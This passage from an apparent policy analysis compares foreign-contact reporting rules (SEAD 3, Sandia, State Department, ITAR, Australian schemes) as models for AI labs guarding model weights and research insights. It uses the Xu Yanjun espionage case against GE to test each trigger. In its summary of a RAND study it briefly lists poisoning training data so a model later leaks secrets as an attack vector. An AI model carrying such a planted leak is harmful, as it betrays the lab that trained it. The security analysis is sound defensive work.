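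The colleague's own position is worse if she is an Indian citizen, because she, her parents, her brother and her school friends in Bangalore are all foreign nationals under the directive. She doesn't have to report her American friends. If a lab redefined "foreign" as foreign to the employee, she would have to report the American she goes climbing with. Her ties in India might still matter to a security team that worries about pressure on relatives. But the directive's test depends on citizenship, so it would no longer cover a relative who became a US citizen, even if he still lived in the same house in Bangalore.

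The consequences of a mistake would also differ. A cleared employee who fails to report can face discipline or lose the clearance, and Jones notes that the failure counts as a security concern separate from the relationship. ODNI assures clearance holders of due process and a chance to appeal if the government denies or revokes their eligibility. A lab's own staff would have only the protection the lab chose to provide, and the lab would be applying wording that security lawyers find hard to interpret.

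The opposite failure concerns Americans. In June 2026, US authorities seized websites with alleged links to China that targeted people with security clearances. Prosecutors said fake consulting companies had persuaded US officials to sell sensitive government information (DiMolfetta, 2026, *China used websites to target security-clearance holders, officials say*). Someone who deals with such a company may never learn the nationality of the people behind it.

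Suppose the company hires a US citizen in Chicago as a consultant, and he offers an AI researcher several hundred dollars to talk for an hour about training large models. The consultant may not know who the client is. He is not a foreign national, so the triggers for close relationships and personal information cannot apply. The intelligence trigger applies only if the researcher already suspects something. In DCSA's exercise, the researcher would reach question 5, answer that the consultant is American, and be instructed not to report.

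The contractor regulation does cover the man from Chicago. It requires companies to report efforts by "any individual, regardless of nationality" to elicit information from a cleared employee, and any contact suggesting that a foreign intelligence service may be trying to exploit one. This requirement would be more useful to a lab than the directive's foreign-contact triggers.

A lab would need to rewrite SEAD 3's duty to report elicitation before using it. The duty covers attempts to obtain classified information or "other information specifically prohibited by law from disclosure". Most of what a frontier lab wants to protect is not classified. Trade secret law punishes theft, but lawyers would have to determine whether that makes an unpublished training method "specifically prohibited by law from disclosure", and a researcher can't be expected to settle that during a phone call. The lab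 would instead have to list the information it wants to protect, starting with model weights and algorithmic insights.

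## How do institutions draw it when foreign contact is part of the job?

Some employers cannot ban foreign contact, or require reports of every instance, because the work would stop. Sandia National Laboratories, which does engineering for American nuclear weapons, makes staff report lasting relationships in which they share a lot of information with a foreigner. The State Department, whose diplomats meet foreigners every day, concentrates on contact with people who seek secrets and with people from high-risk countries who want to meet again. Foreign companies that receive American weapons technology may have to examine an employee's ties to certain countries before letting that employee see it. Sandia's rule fits an AI researcher's work best because it takes account of the research information that two people share, though it would also require researchers to report most foreign coauthors.

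### Lasting relationships at a weapons laboratory

Sandia National Laboratories (2025) gives its workforce a numbered list of 40 things to report, from arrests and bankruptcies to foreign bank accounts. Some items apply to everyone who works there, while others, marked in red, apply only to people who hold a clearance or have applied for one. The usual deadline is two working days.

The broadest item on foreign contact covers "substantive contact" with any foreign national. Sandia defines this as a personal or professional relationship that is "enduring and involves substantial sharing of information", or that endures and creates emotional bonds. The information can be personal, business or research-related.

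Under SEAD 3, the researcher who emailed the French professor for a year would not have to report her while the emails stayed scientific. Sandia would probably require him to, because a year is a long time and the two have shared a lot of research. Sandia's test is better for an employer whose secrets are mostly know-how. But the list doesn't define "enduring" or "substantial", and two honest researchers could easily disagree about whether four months of occasional emails qualify.

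Sandia also applies the term to any association that involves sharing Sandia's information. An AI lab that copied this part of the definition would have to limit it to unpublished information, since a researcher who explains a poster shares the lab's information with everyone who listens.

The definition leaves out emotional bonds with family members. A separate item covers the family tie that Sandia worries about most, an immediate relative moving to or from a "sensitive country" (listed on the counterintelligence office's website). A researcher whose parents have always lived in such a country would have nothing to report under that item, although those parents are just as exposed to pressure as parents who moved there last year. Sandia may well learn about them in some other way, such as a clearance investigation, but a private lab might not.

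Under Sandia's definition, the researcher with about 60 foreign contacts a year would probably file around 14 reports, covering four coauthors and ten old friends. Most of the 40 conference conversations wouldn't need a report, because the contact doesn't continue.

### Requests, webinars and trips

Sandia covers elicitation in two items. The first requires staff to report foreign nationals who make requests that "could be attempts at exploitation or elicitation". The threshold is low because the employee only has to think an attempt possible, and the request need not concern anything secret. The second item covers attempts by anyone, including journalists, but only those seeking classified matter or material that the law specifically prohibits staff from disclosing. An American consultant who asks about an unclassified research method could fall outside both items, and outside SEAD 3 as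 well.

Other items depend on plain facts, so staff don't have to judge anyone's motives:

- taking part in a research or talent recruitment programme that China, Iran, North Korea or Russia sponsors or manages
- taking part in other activities that those four countries sponsor, including jobs, academic posts, grants and contracts
- attending or presenting at any virtual event with a foreign host, whether or not it charges a fee

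The items on the four countries are easy to follow, but they apply only once an employee takes part in a programme. A security team could help most earlier, when the invitation arrives. An employee who thinks the invitation might be an attempt at exploitation has to report it under the elicitation item, but one who is simply flattered may not think to do so. The items also miss offers from other countries, such as the job that a member of the Saudi royal family allegedly discussed with an OpenAI engineer.

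The item on virtual events would be a nuisance at an AI lab. A researcher who watches an online seminar from the University of Toronto with the camera off would have to report it, despite having had no contact with anybody. Sandia might want such reports because a series of webinars can show who is cultivating its staff. But AI researchers watch a lot of foreign talks, and nearly all the reports would be about ordinary seminars.

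Sandia's broadest reporting requirements cover travel. Staff must report all personal foreign trips at least 30 days ahead. On return, they must report unplanned interactions with foreign governments, companies or citizens, apart from routine tourist dealings. Sandia also asks staff to report travel to any country where they expect to discuss sensitive subjects with nationals of sensitive countries, including in chance meetings.

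If an AI lab listed China as a sensitive country and training methods as a sensitive subject, every trip to a major conference would be reportable, because more than a third of the authors at NeurIPS work for Chinese organisations and people go there to discuss training methods. The lab would learn from the report only that its researcher was going to a conference, which it already knew because it had paid for the ticket.

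### Diplomats and the second meeting

The State Department's rules are in volume 12 of its Foreign Affairs Manual (12 FAM). Chapter 260 covers counterintelligence, and chapter 270 lists what employees must report for security reasons.

The core of chapter 260 comes from a presidential directive of August 1993, which ODNI also lists among the authorities for SEAD 3. The State Department's *12 FAM 260 Counterintelligence* (2001) requires employees to report a contact with someone of any nationality, on or off duty, in either of these situations:

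- The person seeks illegal or unauthorised access to classified or otherwise sensitive information.
- The employee is concerned about being the target of actual or attempted exploitation by a foreign entity.

These triggers don't cover ordinary diplomacy. A foreign official who asks what Washington will offer in a negotiation is doing his job, and his American counterpart expects the question. The rule depends on whether the person wants something the diplomat isn't allowed to give, because reporting mere curiosity would be as useless in an embassy as at a poster session. It can only work if employees know what they may not share, which is easier with documents that carry a classification marking than with an unpublished training trick.

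The duty to report a concern about exploitation would also cover a case like the one at the New York gym, but only if the engineer suspected that the woman was acting for someone foreign.

The department has a stricter rule for contact with people from countries where it considers the threat from foreign intelligence services critical. In the 2001 version, employees had to report a national of such a country who tried to establish recurring contact or to get close to them beyond ordinary courtesy. The department rewrote the rule in 2009. Sharon Papp, general counsel of the American Foreign Service Association (AFSA), the diplomats' union, told members in *Important information on revision of rules for reporting foreign contacts* (2009) that unofficial contact became reportable once either person "suggests, agrees to or actually has a second meeting". She wrote that before the change, only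 a suggestion from the foreigner counted.

The second meeting is a clever place to draw the line because it has a date, so the employee doesn't have to decide when an acquaintance became a friend. It also comes before the two people have had time to build the kind of relationship that SEAD 3 or Sandia would make reportable. Even so, the Foreign Service Journal (2009), AFSA's own magazine, misstated the rule, saying it applied if "both parties agree" to a second meeting. By that account, a diplomat who turned down an invitation would have had nothing to report, but under the wording that Papp quoted, the invitation alone was enough to require a report.

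The rule would work less well at an AI conference, where much of the purpose is to arrange further conversations. If 37% of the people our researcher talks to at two conferences work in China, that is about 22 of 60 conversations. If a third of those end with a plan for coffee or a call, the researcher would have to write seven reports. Under the State Department's deadline of one business day, most would be due before the conference ended.

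Diplomats avoid much of this because the second-meeting rule covers only unofficial contact. Under the State Department's current (2025) rules, official contact with a foreign government ordinarily runs through a diplomatic mission, so the embassy presumably knows whom its staff are meeting. A researcher's contacts are harder to classify. Dinner with a foreign professor during NeurIPS may be work, friendship or both, and usually nobody at the lab arranged it or will read a memo about it. A lab that exempted "official" contact would have to decide whether that dinner qualified.

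### Rules that diplomats could not find

The department's experience also shows that a sensible rule can fail when staff don't know it. AFSA had recently represented a number of employees investigated over unreported contacts and travel, and the Foreign Service Journal (2005) concluded from these cases that the requirements were neither well known nor well understood. Many employees didn't realise that they had to report contacts in the United States as well as abroad. Some received reprimands that stayed in their files for a year, and others lost their clearances for long periods while the department investigated. These accounts come from the employees' side, but the department later rewrote the rules with AFSA's lawyers.

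One problem was that the rules overlapped with a separate set from 1988, run by the personnel department, which covered intimate relationships and any relationship with nationals of communist countries. A single contact sometimes required two reports, both on the same form, as a diplomat complained in The Foreign Service Journal in 2007. The department had announced in 1995 that it was replacing the communist-country rule, and many diplomats believed it had, but the change never took effect and the old rule remained until 2009.

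The list of critical-threat countries also caused trouble because it was classified. In 2005, employees could find it only by searching a cable archive on a classified network. The Foreign Service Journal (2011) offered the rule of thumb that if you think a country might be on the list, it probably is. The same article reported that some security officers had told staff to report every foreign Facebook friend, though the department's security bureau confirmed that this was not required.

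Under the bureau's 2001 rules, in return for a report, the security officer checks whether the foreigner has a known background in intelligence gathering and discusses the results with the employee. An employee who isn't sure whether a contact counts can talk to the officer before filing anything. The 2009 revision required a report in cases of doubt. The earlier approach seems better for a lab, since a five-minute conversation can settle many doubtful cases without creating a file on anyone.

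On 21 January 2022 the department put SEAD 3's requirements into chapter 270, so employees can no longer wait until their next clearance form to report close relationships with foreign nationals, whatever their country. They did not have to report relationships from before the change, according to The Foreign Service Journal.

Chapter 260 stayed as it was, although the security bureau told AFSA that it was under review. So by mid-2022 diplomats had two kinds of reporting duty, one for possible approaches (chapter 260) and one for close relationships that could affect a clearance (chapter 270). It makes sense to keep them separate because they cover different dangers, provided that staff can find both in one place.

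### Ties that count under the arms export rules

The International Traffic in Arms Regulations (ITAR) control exports of American weapons and related technical data. Suppose an Italian company has permission to receive drawings of an American missile part, and one of its engineers is a citizen of both Italy and China. Section 126.18 covers whether the company can show him the drawings without asking the US government again.

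The eCFR section *Exemptions regarding intra-company, intra-organization, and intra-governmental transfers to employees* provides a simple route for employees who are nationals only of NATO or EU countries, Australia, Japan, New Zealand or Switzerland. Some countries' laws don't allow companies to sort employees by passport in this way. Companies that can't use the route for that reason can instead rely on a security clearance from their own government, or they can have the employee sign a non-disclosure agreement and screen the employee for "substantive contacts" with countries that the ITAR restricts or prohibits.

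The regulation lists these signs of substantive contacts:

- regular travel to such a country
- recent or continuing contact with its agents, brokers or nationals
- continued demonstrated allegiance to it
- business relationships with people from it
- keeping a home there
- a salary or other continuing payment from it
- any other act that indicates a risk of diversion, meaning that the technology might end up with someone who has no permission to have it

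Under the regulation, nationality alone does not bar an employee from access. But an employee who has substantive contacts with people from the most restricted group of countries, which includes China, is presumed to pose a risk of diversion unless the State Department decides otherwise.

Read literally, this would cover a large part of AI research. "Recent or continuing contact" with a country's nationals has no minimum, so a few emails with a coauthor in Beijing might count, and more than a third of the leading researchers in CSET's study had written a paper with someone in China. The list also includes allegiance, which no employer can measure. The regulation doesn't explain how anyone should demonstrate it, so a manager may end up judging a colleague's politics.

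The State Department intended a milder test when it wrote the rule. Its *International Traffic in Arms Regulations* (2011) answered 32 sets of public comments, several of which asked what "substantive contacts" meant. The department replied that it did not intend to deny people access just because they had relatives in a restricted country, if the contact posed no risk of diversion. Travel there would not automatically disqualify anyone either, but employees would have to disclose it fully, and the company would weigh the risk case by case. Contact with government officials and agents would get closer scrutiny, even if they were family.

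One commenter wanted to keep the older test of nationality or place of birth, and cited the prosecutions of Chi Mak, Greg Chung and Noshir Gowadia, three engineers accused of passing defence technology to China. The department pointed out that all three were naturalised US citizens, so the proposed rule would not have affected their cases. It added that they would have failed a test of substantive contacts.

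The reply is a good argument for looking at what people do and whom they deal with instead of at their passports. But the department knew about the three men's contacts because investigators had uncovered them, whereas a company that screens its staff mostly has to rely on honest answers.

The department also had to decide which workers count as employees, as a lab must with its own contractors. It agreed to include contract workers who have a long-term relationship with the company, work full time and only for that company, work on its premises under its direction, and sign non-disclosure certifications. The staffing agency must have no role in the work beyond supplying the person. The department declined to extend the exemption to universities.

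### The three rules side by side

| | Sandia | State Department | ITAR section 126.18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main trigger | A lasting relationship with substantial sharing or emotional bonds, or a request that could be elicitation | An attempt to get secrets or exploit the employee, a second meeting with someone from a critical-threat country, or a close relationship | Travel, contacts, business ties, a home, pay or allegiance that links an employee to a restricted country |
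| Left out | Brief contacts, and emotional bonds with family | Official contact, unless there is an attempt to get secrets or exploit the employee | Nationality by itself |
| Country lists | Four named countries for programmes and jobs, and a list of sensitive countries for travel and relatives | A classified list of critical-threat countries | A list in the regulation, with a presumption of risk for the most restricted group |
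| Deadline | Two working days, or 30 days before personal travel | One business day under chapter 260, promptly under chapter 270 | Before the employee gets access |

Sandia and the ITAR use almost the same term for different things. An engineer who owns a flat in Shanghai and goes there every summer has "substantive contacts" under the ITAR, even if he knows nobody in the city. At Sandia he would have to report his travel, but he would have no "substantive contact" until he formed a relationship with someone. A lab that borrowed the phrase would have to say which meaning it intended.

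The timing differs because the requirements serve different purposes. ITAR screening checks for ties that might lead an employee to pass technology on, and it takes place before the employee receives any. The section doesn't specify how often a company must repeat the screening, so a tie that forms a month later could go unnoticed for a long time. Sandia and the State Department rely on employees to report contacts as they happen. If a stranger at a conference asks an odd question on Tuesday, the State Department's security team should know by Wednesday and Sandia's by Thursday.

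Country lists do the least harm where they apply to a few formal arrangements, as in Sandia's item on talent programmes, because an employee knows whether she has accepted a grant from the Chinese government. They work worse for casual meetings, where she often has to guess the other person's nationality. All three institutions also have some trigger that depends on behaviour or ties instead of nationality alone, which suggests that people who have tried to run such rules don't find nationality very informative by itself.

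### What a private lab would have to do without

A lab can require contact reports from people who don't hold security clearances. Sandia already applies some of its reporting duties to them, and a private employer can put similar duties in a contract or staff handbook. It can also copy the two-day deadline, the requirement to report possible elicitation, and the State Department's practice of telling employees what the security team found.

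The checks behind that practice are harder to copy. When a diplomat reports a contact in the United States, the department passes the report to the FBI, and reports from embassies can go to the CIA. A lab's security team can search public records and its own files and ask the FBI for help, but the FBI doesn't have to answer. The country lists are also hard to copy, because most lab employees couldn't see a classified one. The lab would have to draw up its own list and tell its staff which countries were on it, including staff who grew up in those countries.

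Penalties would also differ. A lab cannot suspend a clearance or cut short a diplomat's posting, but it can restrict employees' access to model weights or dismiss them. The ITAR places the obligation on the company, which must keep its screening records for five years and show them to the State Department on request. Section 126.18 applies to foreign recipients of American defence technology, so an American lab would be adopting its test voluntarily, with no licence requiring it to screen anyone.

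Just Security has proposed that labs screen employees more closely the more access they have. For most employees, labs would check only immigration status and government lists. They would review the substantive contacts of people who query unreleased models or test models for dangerous biological or cyber abilities. They would look most closely at the few who could move raw model weights or disable a model's safeguards. This would spare most staff the ITAR's long list of questions, although many researchers at a frontier lab use unreleased models every day and would fall into the middle group.

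State employment law may limit how a lab checks the answers. Most frontier labs are headquartered in California, where an employer that obtains an outside firm's investigative report on someone must tell that person the nature and scope of the inquiry, get written permission and let the person request a copy. Tom Lyons of the 2430 Group, which works against economic espionage, told the Senate Judiciary Committee that these requirements can prevent companies from checking for foreign influence, because a counterintelligence assessment shouldn't go to its subject. A June 2026 presidential memorandum lists personnel vetting among the kinds of help the government may offer AI companies. If the government provides that help, agencies could keep the sensitive information and give the lab only a recommendation about access.

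## Which features separate an intelligence approach from ordinary exchange?

An intelligence approach can look just like ordinary collaboration in its first weeks. The booklet *Collaborate with care* (2023), produced for researchers by ASIO, Australia's domestic intelligence agency, lists warning signs such as unsolicited requests for an expert opinion and all-expenses-paid conference trips, but notes that these are often genuine. Still, what people do is a better guide than their nationality, their employer or how long the researcher has known them. The most telling signs are requests that the researcher break their own employer's rules or hide the contact, but these tend to come late. Offers of money and travel come earlier, though they are more often innocent.

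### What 20 experts worried about most

*Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), RAND's study of how AI labs could lose their know-how, relied on the judgement of 20 experts. Ten attended a two-day workshop in San Francisco in May 2025, and the other ten contributed separately. For each method of attack, the experts judged whether adversaries at five levels of capability could carry it out. The levels range from an amateur with a few days and $1,000 to a state operation with 1,000 people and up to $1 billion. The experts also judged how well a lab could defend itself, and the researchers compared the two sets of ratings to see where the proposed defences were too weak or stronger than necessary.

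The resulting catalogue lists 44 methods of attack, or "attack vectors". Of these, 38 come from an earlier RAND report on protecting model weights. The six new ones are elicitation, leaks through former employees, surveillance from outside a building, surveillance from inside it, reading a screen over someone's shoulder, and poisoning training data so that a model later leaks secrets. Most of the new ones would be of little use for stealing a huge file of weights.

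Seven of the 44 vectors are human intelligence, which means getting secrets through people. Besides elicitation and former employees, they are bribery, extortion, seduction, placing a trained agent as a job candidate, and using investments or grants to gain power over a whole organisation. According to Brass-Gershovich and colleagues, workshop participants consistently treated human intelligence as the highest-priority threat, mainly because employees reveal information in casual conversations, conference talks and social events, where technical controls alone cannot prevent this. Participants said that even an idea as important as the transformer's attention mechanism, which underlies modern language models, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

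The panel emphasized this in discussion, but the study doesn't present it as a ranking by score. The panelists were also mostly security specialists. Three of the 20 were experts in human intelligence attacks and only one was an expert in AI research, so the study is a better guide to what security specialists fear than to how researchers talk at conferences.

The study's entry on elicitation explains why researchers are vulnerable to it. They like open technical discussion and may not know which details their employer considers secret. Poster sessions give strangers a reason to ask questions, and people are less careful at dinners and receptions. Elicitation can also happen online, in technical forums and group chats. The study gives real examples for many of its vectors but none for elicitation, possibly because victims rarely notice it. The case for taking elicitation seriously therefore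 rests on the experts' judgement.

The study's example for former employees is the indictment of a Google engineer, whom a jury convicted in January 2026. According to Daily Journal's *United States v. Ding tests the limits of economic espionage* (2026), a later ruling overturned his economic espionage convictions, so the case is now weaker evidence of spying for a state.

### One reporting duty in five security levels

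Brass-Gershovich and colleagues also set out five levels of security, each meant to stop one of the five classes of adversary. The measures that apply to staff become much stricter from level 3 upwards:

- Level 3 adds screening of new employees, random spot checks, and software that flags unusual behaviour by user accounts.
- Level 4 adds limits on foreign travel, reviews of papers and social media posts, searches on leaving secure rooms, and compulsory holidays, during which a stand-in might notice something wrong.
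- Level 5 adds vetting like that for a government clearance and a ban on remote work with protected insights. Staff might even have to live on site, partly to limit unsupervised contact with outsiders.

Of these three levels, only level 4 includes contact reporting. It requires staff with access to the most sensitive insights to disclose all relationships that could create a conflict of interest or a risk of coercion. These disclosures would show who might have leverage over an employee, but they wouldn't cover a stranger who asks odd questions.

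The study treats conversation as one of the main dangers but doesn't require anyone to report a suspicious one. Level 2 includes security training and a way for staff to raise security concerns without fear of reprisal, which a researcher could use to report an approach. Because such reports are voluntary, a lab that followed the study exactly would learn about a researcher's fiancée but might not learn about the woman at the gym.

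### A lecture invitation from Nanjing

The case of Xu Yanjun, an officer of China's Ministry of State Security, shows in unusual detail how an approach can begin as academic exchange. A US jury convicted him in 2021 of conspiring and attempting to steal aviation secrets, and he received 20 years in prison. Judge Davis (2024) set out the facts in *United States v. Xu*, the appeals court opinion that upheld the verdict. Five weeks later, the court issued an amended opinion that again rejected Xu's arguments, according to State Bar of Michigan's *e-Journal Summary* (2024).

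Between 2013 and 2018, Xu and his colleagues invited foreign aviation experts to lecture in China and paid them a fee plus travel costs. Experts from state-owned aviation companies or the Nanjing University of Aeronautics and Astronautics met Xu beforehand to learn which technology he wanted. They talked to the guest during the visit, then judged how valuable the information was and what to ask for next. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese Government Intelligence Officer Sentenced to 20 Years in Prison*, Xu and other officers also hacked or copied computers in hotel rooms while the guests were at dinner. Guests could therefore lose secrets even if they revealed none in the lecture.

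In March 2017, David Zheng, an engineer at GE Aviation in Cincinnati, received a LinkedIn message from Chen Feng, who claimed to run the international cooperation office at a university in Nanjing. Zheng specialised in composite fan blades, a technology that no other company had been able to copy. Chen invited him to give a talk at the university, suggested composite materials in aircraft engines as the subject, and said the university would cover the costs.

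Zheng agreed to speak in May, when he was planning to visit family in China anyway. He warned Chen that an agreement with GE barred him from discussing his work there or sharing the company's proprietary information. But he didn't tell GE about the invitation. Before he left, he copied five of its restricted training documents to his personal computer without permission.

In China, Chen introduced Zheng to Xu, who was posing as "Qu Hui" from a provincial science association. After Zheng's talk, Chen gave him $3,500, which Zheng understood to have come from Xu. When Zheng was back in the United States, Xu told him he was welcome to return to China and give more talks.

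The FBI began to investigate the trip and interviewed Zheng in November 2017. He agreed to cooperate, and the bureau controlled the correspondence from then on. In January 2018 Xu asked for information on system specifications and the design process, and in February he asked for a directory of the files on Zheng's work computer. The two arranged to meet in Europe, and Xu asked Zheng to bring the computer and copy its files to a portable drive before he left. Xu suggested a coffee shop in Belgium so that other GE employees wouldn't see them. Police arrested Xu there in April and found $7,000 in cash, blank memory cards and photographs of Zheng's family.

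### When each rule would have required a report

For each kind of contact rule, the table shows the first event that would have required Zheng to report if the rule had applied to him.

| Type of rule | First reportable event | Date |
|---|---|---|
| Any contact with a foreign national | Chen's first message | March 2017 |
| Contact with a listed institution | Chen's first message, if the list included the university | March 2017 |
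| Offers of money or travel | Chen's offer to cover the costs | Spring 2017, before the trip |
| A second meeting, as at the State Department | Xu's standing invitation, if the rule covered China | About June 2017 |
| A known or suspected intelligence link, as in SEAD 3 | The FBI interview, unless Zheng suspected something earlier | November 2017 |
| A request for restricted information | Xu's request for specifications | January 2018 |
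| A lasting relationship with substantial sharing, as at Sandia | No clear date | Probably months after the trip |
| A continuing bond of affection or obligation, as in SEAD 3 | Possibly none | |

Sandia's separate item on possible elicitation could have applied as soon as Chen suggested a subject, but only if Zheng had wondered why Chen chose it.

A report would have helped most before the trip, when GE could still have checked who Chen was and kept the documents off Zheng's computer. Only three of these rules would reliably have led to a report by then. One of them, the rule on foreign nationals, would have flagged Chen's message along with every other message from abroad, but the rule on money and travel would have singled it out.

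Zheng might not have reported anything. He knew that some subjects were off limits, because he told Chen so, and he copied the documents anyway. But a rule such as "tell us before you accept a paid trip" would have been hard to misunderstand, and he could have followed it without suspecting that Chen worked with a spy.

The later events are weaker evidence of how an approach develops, because by then the FBI was shaping the correspondence and Xu thought he was dealing with a willing source. He might have waited much longer before asking a more reluctant person for specifications.

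### Nationality and affiliation

A nationality trigger covers anyone who approaches openly as a foreigner, starting with the first message, but it misses the American consultant in Chicago and the woman at the gym. It can also stop applying when someone changes citizenship.

Xu's agent Ji Chaoqun was a Chinese citizen studying in Chicago. Xu gave him the names of at least nine people in America to try to recruit, and Ji sent back background reports on them. In 2016 Ji joined the US Army through a programme for foreigners with useful skills. The U.S. Department of Justice says he planned to become a citizen quickly and get a top-secret clearance. If he had become a citizen, a rule about foreign nationals would no longer have covered him, even if he had kept working for Xu.

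Almost every innocent foreign contact sets off this trigger, so the hypothetical researcher might have to report all 60 in a year.

Davis notes that Xu generally chose targets who had connections to China, but the connection could be slight. Xu had someone plant malware on the computer of another target, a French employee of an aircraft engine manufacturer whose connection was that he often travelled to its Chinese factory for work. Such connections may therefore be a poor reason for an employer to watch its employees instead of the people who contact them.

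Affiliation is easier to apply than nationality because people usually give their institution on a name badge or in an email. A security team can also check it. In Zheng's case, GE could have asked the university whether Chen Feng ran the office he claimed to run, but the answer would not have settled the matter because people at the university were helping Xu.

The trigger fails when a spy uses a harmless-looking organisation as cover. Xu presented himself to Zheng as an official of a science association, then travelled to Belgium as an employee of a technology information centre in Nanjing. ASIO warns that foreign services send people who pretend to be journalists, academics or think tank members, and that some of their collectors really hold those jobs.

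The number of innocent contacts the trigger catches depends on which institutions are listed. If the list includes Tsinghua University, the largest contributor to NeurIPS in 2025, the trigger will catch many people who are only presenting their papers. A list of a few military research institutes would catch far fewer, but an intelligence service could send its invitations through an institution that isn't on it.

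### How long the relationship has lasted

A time-based reporting trigger can catch slow recruitment. ASIO describes contacts that begin with an internship, a language exchange or an offer of payment for writing a paper. Once the two people know each other, the recruiter asks for small tasks and information in return for money or other rewards. The information need not be secret at first, and the demands grow over time. A rule that required a report after, say, three months of contact would give the security team a chance to intervene before the demands became serious.

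A test that looks only for gradual approaches would miss anyone who works faster. A stranger can get a researcher to reveal a training trick over one lunch. Zheng had copied GE's documents about two months after Chen's first message, before he had met Chen.

The trigger also mostly catches people the researcher has good reason to trust. The hypothetical researcher's ten old friends would all be reportable, as would coauthors who work on a paper for more than a few months. A change in a long relationship is more informative than the relationship's length. If a classmate has written about family and football for ten years, a sudden question about an unreleased model stands out more than the same question from a stranger at a poster session.

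An example from ASIO shows that familiarity is weak evidence that a contact is harmless. In 2007 a foreign doctoral student at Duke University arranged for a research team from his home country to visit the laboratory where he worked. The visitors photographed equipment, including prototypes, and the FBI says that someone then rebuilt the entire laboratory abroad. The student belonged to the department and the visit was of an ordinary kind, but a colleague could have reported the photography.

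### What the other person wants to know

A trigger based on information covers an American consultant and a French professor equally, and it concerns what a lab wants to protect. Its main weakness is timing, because early questions can be harmless. Chen suggested a broad subject that an engineer could discuss without revealing secrets, and the request for specifications came ten months after his first message. The Victorian Government's *Protocol for reporting suspicious contacts*, which covers officials in the Australian state, says that foreign services also want information that is neither sensitive nor classified, as long as it isn't normally public.

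The trigger also works only if researchers know what is secret, which can be unclear at an AI lab. A researcher who refuses to describe the lab's training method might still tell a visitor, out of sympathy, that the visitor's favourite idea never worked at the lab either, without realising that this may also be secret.

How many innocent contacts this trigger catches depends heavily on its wording. "Asks specific questions about your work" covers most of the 40 conference conversations in a year. "Keeps asking for unpublished details after you have declined" probably covers very few of them, although nobody seems to have counted.

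Questions about people also deserve attention, because an intelligence recruiter has to decide whom to approach. A DCSA (2021) pamphlet for defence contractors lists business or personal contacts who ask about coworkers or job duties as suspicious. Ji's background reports show how an intelligence service can use the answers. But headhunters ask the same questions as part of their job, and they often contact AI researchers.

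For partners with a written agreement, a better test from the same pamphlet is whether a request goes beyond that agreement. If two organisations have agreed to share test results, a question about how one of them trained its model is outside the agreement, whatever the reason for asking.

### Payment, secrecy and private channels

Suspicious conduct covers several signs, and they differ greatly in how often innocent people show them.

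Payment is one of the earliest signs, and in Zheng's case it appeared before he had agreed to travel. But universities and conferences routinely pay for a speaker's flights, and some add a fee, so a well-known researcher might report several such offers a year, though most of a lab's staff would probably report none. An offer of money is easy to recognise, and a security team can check most hosts in a few minutes. The woman at the gym offered only lunch, so looking for payment would not have exposed her.

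A move to private channels is much weaker evidence of an intelligence approach. ASIO tells researchers to be wary of people who try to contact them outside official academic channels, but researchers who meet at a conference often swap phone numbers because messaging is convenient. Chen made his first contact on LinkedIn, where people expect messages from strangers in their profession. The move is more suspicious if the other person insists on it or refuses, without giving a reason, to write to a work address.

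A request to keep the contact secret from the employer is rarer and more serious. Xu's choice of a coffee shop away from Zheng's colleagues is a clear example. But one very common innocent reason for such secrecy is that people looking for a new job don't want their present employer to know. A lab that made every secret conversation reportable would require staff to report their own job interviews, and many would ignore the rule. If the lab exempted job interviews, a spy could avoid being reported by posing as a recruiter.

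The strongest sign is a request to break the employer's rules, such as by bringing a work computer to a meeting with an outsider. DCSA's pamphlet includes this too. Hardly any innocent contact would make such a request, so a lab could investigate every report of one. But by the time someone asks, the researcher may already have taken money or revealed something, and may be afraid to report the request.

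Several weak signs together can be much stronger evidence of an intelligence approach than any one alone. By the time Zheng agreed to go to Nanjing, he had an unsolicited invitation from a stranger, an offer to pay for the trip, and a suggested subject close to the work he had promised not to discuss. Each of these is normal in academic life, but the combination is less common. All three signs were visible before he copied any documents.

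### Australia's contact reporting scheme

Some governments already require reports based on behaviour. Under the Victorian Government's protocol, which supplies reports to ASIO's contact reporting scheme, state officials should report contact with "anyone, including foreign nationals" that seems suspicious, unusual or persistent, or that becomes ongoing.

The protocol's warning signs include:

- an inordinate interest in the official's work, social life or personal activities
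- a fascination with one particular aspect of the work
- an introduction to another person who shares that interest
- inappropriate gifts or hospitality
- encouragement to do something questionable or illegal

Zheng would have seen the third sign when Chen introduced "Qu Hui". Officials should report a suspicious contact even if they revealed nothing, because a report can help show a wider pattern.

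The Victorian rule exempts official meetings if someone produces minutes or another formal record of the topics discussed. Requiring a record solves a problem with the State Department's exemption for official contact, which leaves an AI lab to decide whether dinner with a foreign professor is work. A lab could accept a shared project log as the record. Dinner would still be reportable if the professor had suggested it, because the Victorian protocol requires a report whenever anyone seeks social contact outside official meetings, whether through an email, a sports club or a language class.

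That requirement would be unworkable at a conference, where people constantly invite one another to dinner. "Ongoing" is also too broad, since it includes every coauthor and friend. It describes only how long a contact lasts, whereas the Victorian rule's other three terms, "suspicious, unusual or persistent", describe behaviour. An AI lab would do better to keep those three and either drop "ongoing" or limit it to contacts the lab doesn't already know about.

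Other Australian institutions use similar wording with a narrower scope. AGSVA, the agency that vets people for federal security clearances, requires clearance holders to report "suspicious, unusual, persistent, regular or ongoing" contact, but only with foreign nationals. This rule would cover the American consultant in Chicago but not an Australian consultant in Melbourne doing the same job. James Cook University's *Foreign Contact Concern Report* adds people who seek information they don't need for their job. That test suits a government office but is hard to apply at a university, because an academic's job includes being curious about other people's work.

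Companies and universities can report to ASIO too. On its online portal, ASIO asks them to go to their own security manager first, and to contact ASIO directly if they have no suitable manager or the concern remains unresolved. A researcher at a small start-up with no security team could therefore report a suspicion directly to ASIO.

### The duty on US defence contractors

Section 117.8 of the Code of Federal Regulations contains the suspicious-contact duty that would cover the American consultant in Chicago. The words "regardless of nationality" were already in the version of the rule that *Reporting Suspicious Contacts*, from DSS (now DCSA), summarised in 2012. Unlike that summary, the current text mentions elicitation. It doesn't say that the "information" elicited must be classified, so it seems to cover a question about an unclassified training method. However, it refers readers to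 SEAD 3 for what to report, and SEAD 3 covers only classified or legally protected information. A lab that borrowed the wording should drop the reference to SEAD 3.

The regulation makes the company responsible for reporting to the government. Employees tell the company's security officer about contacts, and the officer reports suspicious ones to the agency that supervises the contract. If the company learns of actual, probable or possible espionage at one of its sites, it must also promptly send a written report to the FBI.

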